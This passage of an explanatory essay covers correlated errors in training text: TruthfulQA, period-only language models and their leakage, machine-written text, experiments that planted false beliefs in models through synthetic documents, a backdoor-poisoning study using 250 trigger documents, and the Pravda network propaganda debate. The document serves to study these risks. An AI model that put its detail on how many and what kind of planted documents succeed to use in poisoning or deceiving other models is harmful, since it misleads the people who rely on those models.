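With independent writers, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The effective number of sources is the number of independent writers whose average would vary just as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

| Correlation of errors | 10 sources count as | 1,000 sources count as | 1,000,000 sources count as |
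|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$. With a fairly weak correlation of 0.1, ten sources are worth about five independent ones, and a million are worth about ten.

Popular misconceptions make writers' errors correlated even when nobody copies anybody. Suppose that writers answer yes-or-no questions and are right 60% of the time on average. On three quarters of topics, 69% of them answer correctly, but on the remaining quarter, where a misconception is popular, only 33% do. This pattern gives a correlation of about 0.1 between any two writers' errors. Among a thousand writers, the majority is almost always right on the ordinary topics and almost always wrong on the misconceptions, so it is right on about 75% of topics. The majority of eleven independent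 writers, each right 60% of the time, would do about as well. Adding another million writers from the same population would leave the figure at 75%, and a reader couldn't tell from a simple count of answers which topics the majority gets wrong.

The effective number is only a rough guide to accuracy, because it describes how much an average varies and does not determine how often a majority is right. Writers might instead be independent on nine topics in ten and all repeat a single author on the tenth. The correlation would still be 0.1, but the majority would be right about 96% of the time. The number of topics on which the majority is wrong matters most.

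### When agreement counts as evidence

C. I. Lewis argued that we can trust unreliable witnesses when they agree, because there are many wrong stories they could tell and only one true one. If they tell the same story without having conferred, the simplest explanation is that it is true. The philosopher Erik Olsson replied that this argument works only if the witnesses are independent and each report has some credibility of its own.

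A small example shows both conditions. Two witnesses choose among ten possible answers, each equally likely beforehand to be true. Each witness is right 40% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. If they are independent, they agree on the truth with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and on some wrong answer with probability 9 × (0.6/9)² = 0.04. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.16/0.20, or 80%. If the second witness only copies the first, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 40% of the time.

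| Situation | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Three independent witnesses | 96% |
| Two independent witnesses | 80% |
| The second witness copies the first half the time | 47% |
| The second witness always copies the first | 40% |
| Two independent witnesses, but half of all answers are the same popular mistake | 39% |
| Two independent witnesses who are each right 10% of the time, as if guessing | 10% |

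The last row illustrates Olsson's condition of individual credibility. In the row above it, which resembles a misconception, neither witness has heard the other. Each is right 40% of the time but gives the same popular wrong answer 50% of the time. When the two agree, their answer is slightly less likely to be right than a single witness's report. A report of the popular answer has no credibility of its own, because these witnesses give that answer more often when it is false than when it is true.

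For agreement among writers in a corpus to support a claim, they must have written separately and had some contact with the facts that could have led them away from the popular answer. If a thousand people write that a certain river is the longest in the world because they each learned it at school, their agreement is mostly evidence of what their textbooks said.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular mistakes. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Some people would answer them wrongly because of a false belief, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The models included GPT-2 and GPT-3, early systems from OpenAI. The largest models were generally the least truthful,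 although larger models did better on most other language tests.

A model may give a false answer because it has learned the training distribution badly, as when it gets a multiplication wrong. A larger model learns the distribution better and should make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a model produces an imitative falsehood because it has correctly learned that people tend to give that false answer to the question. Lin and colleagues therefore expected larger models to produce more imitative falsehoods, a pattern they called "inverse scaling".

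Lin and colleagues tested whether odd wording in the questions had confused the larger models. They wrote control questions that had the same syntax but did not touch on any misconception, and larger models did better on those. Wording is therefore an unlikely cause, which supports the explanation by imitation, although the test does not link any particular false answer to documents in the corpus.

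The benchmark has weaknesses that affect even the 2021 figures. For 437 of the questions, the researchers discarded drafts that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which lowers that model's score by design. They wrote the other 380 without this filter but still aimed them at misconceptions. Because replies such as "no comment" count as truthful, a model could score perfectly by refusing to answer, so the truthfulness score alone does not measure how much a model knows.

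The results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models trained chiefly to imitate web text. Lin and colleagues concluded that finetuning with other objectives was more promising than making such models larger. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so later corpora may contain them, along with articles that discuss them. Developers can also use post-training to correct well-known misconceptions, and a high score achieved this way would not show how the model handles less well-known mistakes.

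Researchers can write a question about a misconception only if they already know that it is one. For the knuckle question, the correction was in print when the models were trained, even if it was less common than the mistake. An error that everyone shared would appear in the benchmark's answer key as the truth.

### Models trained only on old text

Old text offers a way around this limit, because today's readers know many things that no writer knew in 1913. A period model is trained only on text written before a chosen year. Its corpus contains no correction for anything people discovered later, so neither majority agreement nor a reliable writing style can favor the true answer.

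*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries. The paper compares it with several other period models, including GPT-1900, whose training text stops at 1900. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) uses 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, as copyright still restricted American works from that year onward. The Polish series in *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) uses about 3.1 billion words, most of them from periodicals. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model trained on 12,262 books.

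| Model | Text | Parameters | Later material that got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | The founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918; the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| Talkie | English, before 1931 | 13 billion | Roosevelt's presidency; the Second World War; the United Nations |
| GPT-1900 | English, up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | Some knowledge of about 0.2% of the later events in one test |
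| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | Up to 349 million | Translations of Proust from the late 1930s |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, before 1840 | 983 million | Thousands of notes by a 1924 editor of a medical classic |

Keeping later knowledge out is hard because a document's date comes from a catalogue, and catalogues contain errors. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their books. They still found information about the Civil Rights Act in their model, and traced it to a journal volume that the catalogue had dated by the year the journal began. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of Talkie still produced the names of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version also contains information about the division of Germany.

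Kocur found the word "hitler" in 331 documents that the catalogues dated between 1800 and 1918. He removed documents with such markers, but some apparent signs of later text were false. The date 1989 in an encyclopaedia entry was a scanning error for 1289, and a loan contract of 1908 mentioned 1968 because the last payment was due then. In all he excluded 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text. He estimates that known or possible later text from the one source whose records he checked in this way makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the remaining corpus. He did not measure the risk in other sources.

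The Chinese books had no publication dates, so Liu initially assigned each one to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting corpus contained almost nothing from the two centuries before 1840 but some scattered twentieth-century material. Liu then used a modern language model to classify 9,643 books from their titles, catalogue entries and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or scholars. When he searched the cleaned corpus for markers that his rules had not used, he still found at least four books from after 1840.

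### How well the cutoffs hold

Luo and colleagues asked several period models about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Their strict criterion required a model to give the right year and say something correct that was not in the question. Their relaxed criterion dropped the requirement for the year.

| Model, after post-training | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, relaxed |
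|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events are only partly reassuring. TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of the events its corpus was supposed to cover, so it would probably fail to recall most of what had leaked in too. Luo and colleagues note this problem, and found leakage mainly in the models that could recall earlier events.

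Researchers can measure a model's surprise at an event without asking it questions. They compute how many bits the model needs to predict a description of the event, which is the training loss applied to a new passage. TypewriterLM, Talkie and GPT-1900 all needed more bits for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's figures stayed roughly flat.

Liu applied a version of this test to a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. Measured against a modern model, events after 1840 were about 38% harder for Lüshi-1840 to predict than events up to 1820. Four modern general-purpose models showed no such difference in the same comparison. The difficulty began to rise before 1840, however, because the court chronicles that supplied most of the corpus's recent material end in 1820. In smaller models that Liu trained, the rise was 33% without later court records and 16% with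 them. A period model's knowledge may therefore end before the year in its name, depending on which sources survive for each decade.

### Period beliefs and prejudices

A period model can at least be compared with its own era. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers taken from books, letters, newspapers and trial records of the time. It tests Talkie and a version of the same design trained on modern web text, measuring how often each model gives the period answer a higher probability than any of several alternatives.

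| Task | Talkie, trained on text before 1931 | Same design, trained on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period texts | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing from a stated viewpoint | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The two models share a design, so most of the difference between them probably comes from their training text. Style may also contribute, since some alternatives were wrong only because they sounded too modern. When models wrote answers freely, the period models did clearly worse than commercial ones.

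Talkie's higher scores here measure consistency with period texts, because Underwood and colleagues took the correct answers from them. If an encyclopaedia of 1897 was wrong about something, a model would gain a point for repeating the mistake. On ordinary tests of knowledge, though, Levine and colleagues found that Talkie did worse than its web-trained twin. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap, and they suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain some of the rest.

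Writers of the same era also disagree. One of the *Chronologic* questions asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The expected answer reflects the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had introduced it. One of the wrong alternatives comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. Both views were in print, and the colonial one would have been better represented in a corpus drawn mainly from British and American libraries. Underwood and colleagues also warn that a model of old texts may not represent the minds that produced them, since the written record is a biased sample of what people did and thought.

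Kocur gives the most detailed account of period prejudice. When he prompted the Polish models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase newspapers of the time used, the two larger ones continued it like a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the antisemitic press. The 349-million-parameter model wrote in the tone of a demographic study and invented contradictory figures, first giving 700,000 foreign Jews and then, three lines later, 82,000 in the whole province. It had evidently learned from old newspapers how such an argument sounds.

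These prompts asked for the topic, so Kocur also ran a test with 2,577 neutral ones. About 12% of the larger model's continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of those 320 passages and, using a written criterion, judged three prejudiced. If the sample is representative, that is roughly 1% of all continuations, but three cases are far too few for a reliable rate. Prejudice of this kind combines factual claims with hostility, and many newspapers supported the factual claims by repeating them. A reader who had only those newspapers would have had trouble finding the refutation.

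### Inferring what nobody had yet written

Training text can contain evidence against a shared error even when no page corrects it. Astronomers knew decades before 1911 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and they published their measurements. A capable enough reader of that literature might infer that the theory was wrong. Levine and colleagues cite a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

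Neither Talkie nor TypewriterLM has done anything like this. Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein test as a possible use for period models that are free of leakage, but their own model has some leakage. Levine and colleagues' closest experiment tested computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed period models a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and that share grew slowly with scale. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

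That success required working out a consequence of the information in the prompt, and the prompt came from people who already knew how to program. It does not show that a model can reject a belief that its whole corpus supports.

Without such help, the Polish model filled gaps with the closest match in its training text. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one, and the Warsaw Uprising to 1830–31, when an earlier uprising took place. The Chinese model did better with an unfamiliar word. It explained that a "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for a train, is so called because it has the force of fire. These continuations are coherent by the standards of the corpus, and a reader from the period might have found them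 plausible.

The models are small by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about what a much larger one could infer. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model with roughly the ability of the original ChatGPT. If such a model appeared to make a discovery, researchers would need to search its training text carefully for newer material, because one misdated physics journal could supply the answer.

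### Copying between documents

Shared beliefs reduce the effective number of sources even when authors write separately. Copying reduces it further, since a copy has a correlation of 1 with its original. Developers try to remove copies before training, and the period corpora show how common copies are. Liu dropped 1,388 books, about a tenth of those he had selected, because at least 70% of each one's sampled clauses also appeared in a larger book. Kocur removed 418 documents, many of which were the same scan or newspaper issue under different catalogue numbers.

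Methods for removing duplicates look for repeated wording. Kocur's software compared sequences of five words, and he notes that it fails to match two editions of the same work if their spelling differs. It has even less to match when a journalist retells a false story in new words. These methods therefore stop copies of a page from being counted repeatedly, but they do not identify differently worded pages that all depend on the same mistaken source.

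Selection can also create dependence between sources. The newspapers in the Polish corpus disagreed about a great deal, but one library in Kraków digitised nearly four fifths of the corpus, and whatever its librarians chose not to collect is missing from every decade.

### Machine-written text

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from, which gives errors a new way to become correlated. Suppose 100 people each write a page answering the same question. Thirty-five give the true answer, 40 repeat a popular misconception, and 25 give various other wrong answers. A model that matches this corpus and always outputs its most likely answer will give the misconception. If website owners then publish 50 pages with the model's answer, the misconception's share rises from 40% to 60%, and the true answer's share falls from 35% to 23%. The extra 50 pages add no independent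 evidence, because no one has observed anything new.

Machine-written text amplifies whichever answer the model prefers, so its effect on accuracy depends on the question. It would strengthen the truth if the true answer had been the most common one to begin with. It does the most harm on misconceptions, where the model already prefers the wrong answer, and it makes them harder to detect because a smaller share of the text contradicts them.

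This influence is unusually easy to see in period models, because anything modern in them must have come from outside the period. When Levine and colleagues tried recent image-reading models for transcribing old pages, the models inserted modern facts into the text. Levine's team also used Anthropic's Claude to rate Talkie's answers in post-training, and an earlier version of Talkie came out of this stage writing numbered lists like those in a web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring each answer in their post-training data to use only words from one passage of pre-1913 text, plus a short list of function words. But they still used modern models to write many of the questions and to judge the quality of the examples.

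The test also relied on a modern model. Luo and colleagues kept only historical events that one of Google's Gemini models could describe and date correctly, which removed 404 of 2,148 questions. They then used the same model to grade the answers. They acknowledge that this biases the results towards events the modern model knows. A question about an obscure event that Gemini got wrong would have been dropped, even if a period model could answer it.

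### Correlated errors across models

A user who asks several assistants the same question may take their agreement as confirmation. Levine and colleagues argue that modern models are all closely related because they learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models generated. The formula for sources also applies to models. Five models whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would count as about 1.7 independent models.

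A good way to detect this correlation is to count how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Comparing their accuracy does not reveal it, since both can score 80% while failing on different questions. If each question has ten options and errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, independent models would choose the same wrong answer on about 11% of the questions they both miss. A much higher rate means the errors have a common cause, which could be a shared corpus, text that one model wrote for the other, or a wrong answer that is especially plausible. In all three cases, the models' agreement gives a user less confirmation than it seems to.

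Sharing training data does not make models interchangeable, though. Kocur asked five current models to judge 301 of the Polish passages for prejudice, using the same written criterion. The strictest model called 6.3 times as many passages prejudiced as the most lenient one did. Their errors may still overlap, because the passages a lenient model flagged could be a subset of those a strict one flagged, and the rates alone don't show whether they were. Kocur based his count of prejudiced passages on his own reading, not on the automated verdicts.

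## Lies and planted falsehoods

Some writers want readers to believe something false, whereas misconceptions can spread without anyone intending it. Lies are harder to average away than random errors, because liars with the same motive all distort the facts in the same direction.

Liars also imitate sincere writers, which weakens the clues that separate good sources from bad ones. In the earlier example of 100 documents, about 25 of the 31 with footnotes were right, or roughly 80%. If someone adds 20 false documents with footnotes, the share falls to about 25 of 51, or 49%, so footnotes become much weaker evidence that a document is right, even though the honest documents haven't changed.

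Liars can also choose subjects that few honest writers have covered. If honest writers have published 1,000 documents with the correct answer to a question, a campaign would need 1,001 to make its own answer the most common, but if they have published only three, four are enough. If a campaign invents an event, such as a battle, there may be no documents that contradict it, because journalists rarely report that something did not happen. Planted documents that all agree form a coherent error, which pretraining has no general tendency to remove.

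### Twenty-four planted claims

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how thoroughly planted documents can change a model's answers. They wanted to know whether safety researchers could control what a model treats as true, but their results also indicate what a liar with access to the training data could achieve. They used synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Most of the experiments planted a single claim in a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open assistant model from Meta.

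The researchers described each of 24 false claims in several paragraphs about a world where it was true, with supporting details and consequences. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in the world where it was true, including news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The documents averaged about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim to produce, or $16 with a cheaper model. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture.

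The claims fell into four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example | What it contradicted | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data | The strictest internal test could not tell any of these claims from true ones |
| Events the training data covered | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | News reports | The strictest test missed three claims out of five |
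| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge | The claims mostly survived challenges, but the strictest test detected them |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history | The claims often failed under challenge, and the strictest test detected them |

A model could learn to repeat a sentence without using it anywhere else, so Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the planted claims affected other tasks. They asked the model trained on the cake claim to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The finetuned models usually gave answers that fitted the planted claims, but did so less often when the claims were egregious and the tasks were practical, such as coding. A persuasive instruction in the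 prompt had a similar effect to finetuning, but editing the model's parameters directly, without any documents, did not.

The researchers next tested whether models would give up the false claims when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. Models that had received the claim only in a prompt often gave it up, while finetuned models mostly defended it and sometimes cited invented details from the planted documents. More time to reason made little difference. A finetuned version of Qwen3-32B, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, wrote that cake recipes commonly advise 350°F but still chose 450°F. Across the claims in that experiment, the model switched between the false claim and the true one partway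 through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. A probe can find a truth direction, which separates statements labelled true from those labelled false. The researchers trained a probe on general knowledge and applied it to the finetuned models. For most claims outside the egregious class, it classified the planted statement as true and the correct one as false.

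A stricter probe did better. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, then trained the probe to separate true from false and tested it on subjects it had not seen. It detected most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. This does not prove that the model represents the detected claims as false, because the machine-written documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may partly have picked up on that.

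Training on the egregious claims can have an uneven effect. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The scores leave out some uncertainty, because another language model graded the answers and the researchers dropped answers that did not clearly fit either version.

### Which documents worked

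Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Models typically began to adopt the planted claims at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible claims, but for one egregious claim, the rate of agreement fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

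Before finetuning, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the false answer. Across the 24 claims, this probability explained around 60% of the variation in most of the later scores. The model's ratings of how plausible each claim was were less predictive.

To find out what makes a document effective, the team started with poor ones that contradicted the invented world, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent with that world and stating the claim more directly each helped considerably, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but worse when a task depended on the claim indirectly.

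The apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference when Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered some scores, though it also made many of the documents more generic.

This may be compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that models favour claims in newspaper style. In their experiments, the competing claims were equally common, so a small preference could decide the result. The documents of Slocum and colleagues agreed with each other, and only the model's earlier training contradicted them. Credibility may matter mainly when a model's sources disagree. If so, consistent but crude pages could plant a falsehood more effectively than polished pages that contradict each other.

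### Documents that carry a warning

Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to the planted documents. A short one said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the story and identified the false parts. Both weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, which announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan", had no effect on belief in the plausible claims. Yet the models easily identified the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

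The training objective does not require this outcome. A perfect predictor would learn that the false claim follows the warning and keep its old answer everywhere else. The models carried the claim over to contexts without a warning, so the failure was in how they generalised.

One kind of label did keep the model from adopting the claims. The team trained a model on chats instead of documents and began each chat with an instruction that described the false story, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction for the test, the model answered as it had before training. The same approach worked less well with ordinary documents, where it fully blocked only the egregious claims.

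Slocum and colleagues suggest that telling the model to pretend confined the change to a role it was playing. A simpler explanation is that the instruction contained the false story, so the model could copy it from the prompt without storing it in its parameters. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the story and was much less effective. Stating that a text was false protected these models much less than most readers would expect.

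### From finetuning to pretraining

A false claim would compete with more text in a pretraining corpus than these claims did in the finetuning experiments. Half of all the finetuning documents supported one claim, few if any contradicted it, and the model saw these documents after all its other training. In pretraining, the same documents would be mixed with a vast amount of unrelated text and any accurate documents on the subject.

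Concentrated training can also make a model bring up the planted subject where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues planted a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model suggested a character who had lost her sister to ALS and was moved by the Relyvrio results. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made this less common. Starting each planted document with a fixed tag also helped, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly when the tag was present.

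Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that finetuning Qwen3-8B on documents about a single false claim made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. Its scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed. Synthetic document finetuning may therefore owe some of its success to generally weakening the model's distinction between real and unreal. The weakening was only partial, however. When Sutradhar and Roger decoded the model's internal activations, words such as "false" and "wrong" still appeared for false claims it had not been trained on.

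A model can also learn a pattern from very few documents during pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough, and in a related experiment the effect gradually weakened as training continued on clean text.

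In this study, the outcome depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. In Krestnikov's experiments, it depended on how common the false answer was relative to the true one. The two results are compatible because few or no honest documents contradicted the planted uses of the trigger phrase. Honest documents do contradict a false claim about a well-covered subject, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them.

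Souly and colleagues tested a hidden behaviour, not whether models accept false claims, so their result does not show that 250 documents can make a model repeat any chosen falsehood. But an invented event resembles their trigger phrase in one respect, since a single author can supply nearly everything written about it.

### The Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether Russian propagandists already influence language models in this way. The dispute centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network began in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has spread at least 207 provably false claims.

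NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, brought the network to wide attention in March 2025. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the network's sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated the sites' false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers and gave inconclusive replies in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

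There is fairly good evidence that some propagandists want to influence models. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference there that Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* describes the Pravda sites as so hard for people to use that machines seemed to be the main audience. The project calls this strategy of mass-producing false stories to manipulate a model's output "LLM grooming".

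Leaked plans support the same conclusion. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises a Bloomberg report on documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The agency planned reference websites for AI developers to scrape, more than 200,000 pages for an operation aimed at Germany, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The plans establish intent but are weak evidence of success, and propaganda contractors have a reason to exaggerate their influence to the people who pay them.

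In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the strategy was working. They ran 13 prompts several times each, from Britain and Switzerland, on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly without endorsing the claim.

Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, all in response to prompts about very specific claims. Fourteen of these answers were to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 were to prompts written by Alyukov and colleagues. Prompts about broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked produced no Pravda citations. The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists.

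They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Responding to a similar concern about wording, Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that even innocent questions had produced misinformation. The study by Alyukov and colleagues is also limited, because its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, three of them broad, and so provide much less evidence than 416 independent answers would.

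The two explanations are also less opposed than they appear in the debate. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to affect many kinds of prompt, but a sensible propagandist would concentrate on subjects that nobody else is writing about, and can create one by inventing a story. Their results are good evidence that volume alone cannot overwhelm well-covered facts, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation of obscure ones.

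### Subjects with few sources

Tests support the view that coverage matters a great deal. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. When they repeated it, Claude presented it as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%.

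One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Claude relayed the Russian defence ministry's announcement but added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave four kinds of answer in eight responses, from finding no evidence for the capture to stating it as fact.

GDI deliberately chose subjects with poor coverage, so its figures do not show how often people encounter propaganda in ordinary use. Other tests give lower rates. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims published by a sanctioned Russian organisation that presents itself as a human rights group. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6% of answers used the organisation's material in ways that could spread its propaganda, while 52% rejected or refuted the claims. OpenAI objected that the version of its model tested was no longer in use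 and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.

| Test | What the questions covered | Answers that helped the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda claims, some well known and some very obscure | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026, as reported by Lasi.lv | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% |
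| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | About 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral |

The last row multiplies the share of answers that repeated a claim by the share of those answers that presented it as true. The four tests used different models and definitions, so the table cannot show whether chatbots are improving. It does suggest that the choice of questions strongly affects the result.

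The most favourable recent evidence comes from a project that NewsGuard itself took part in. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The reporter, Huo, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

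A lie about a new event can spread before anyone has checked it. In October 2026, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This shortage of reliable information, called a data void, may last only until reporters investigate, but that can be long enough to affect an election.

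Estimates of how many people see such answers are very uncertain. The American Sunlight Project estimates 500,000 or more a month in the European Union for questions related to Ukraine. It based this on survey data on who uses chatbots for news, the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic, and further assumptions about how people use chatbots. It also used the number of people who get news from chatbots as a rough count of monthly visits, although one person may visit many times or hardly at all.

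### Live search and training text

Most of this evidence concerns live search. Many chatbots look up web pages while answering a question and add the text to the model's prompt, so a false page can affect an answer on the day it appears. Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu* notes that the Demos researchers distinguish this from manipulating training data. The Volnoye claim dates from July 2026, so the models in GDI's test probably found it by searching.

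Planting pages does not guarantee that a search will find them. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR counted over 800,000 articles on the German version of the Pravda site, but chatbots named the network as a source in only two of 30 queries. Removing the pages does not necessarily correct the answer. When GDI blocked 191 propaganda sites from Claude's searches, the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. About as many answers agreed with the false claims as before, although the sample was too small to detect a modest change. The same claims may have been available on other sites.

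It is much less clear whether the Pravda network has changed what models learn in training. Dividing its 3.6 million articles equally among 207 false claims would give each claim about 17,000, more than Slocum and colleagues typically needed in finetuning. But many of the articles cover other subjects, they are in dozens of languages, and developers remove duplicates and filter out some unreliable sites before pretraining. The finetuning figure also comes from a setting with far less competing text than pretraining.

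False claims may also reach a corpus through more trusted pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles cite Pravda sites. A developer who excludes the network's pages could still train on a Wikipedia sentence that relies on one of them.

To measure the effect on training, researchers would need to turn off live search and compare models trained with and without the network's articles. A falsehood that also appeared in answers from the model trained without the articles would have to come from somewhere else, such as other sites that repeat it or the wording of the question.

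## Fiction in the training text

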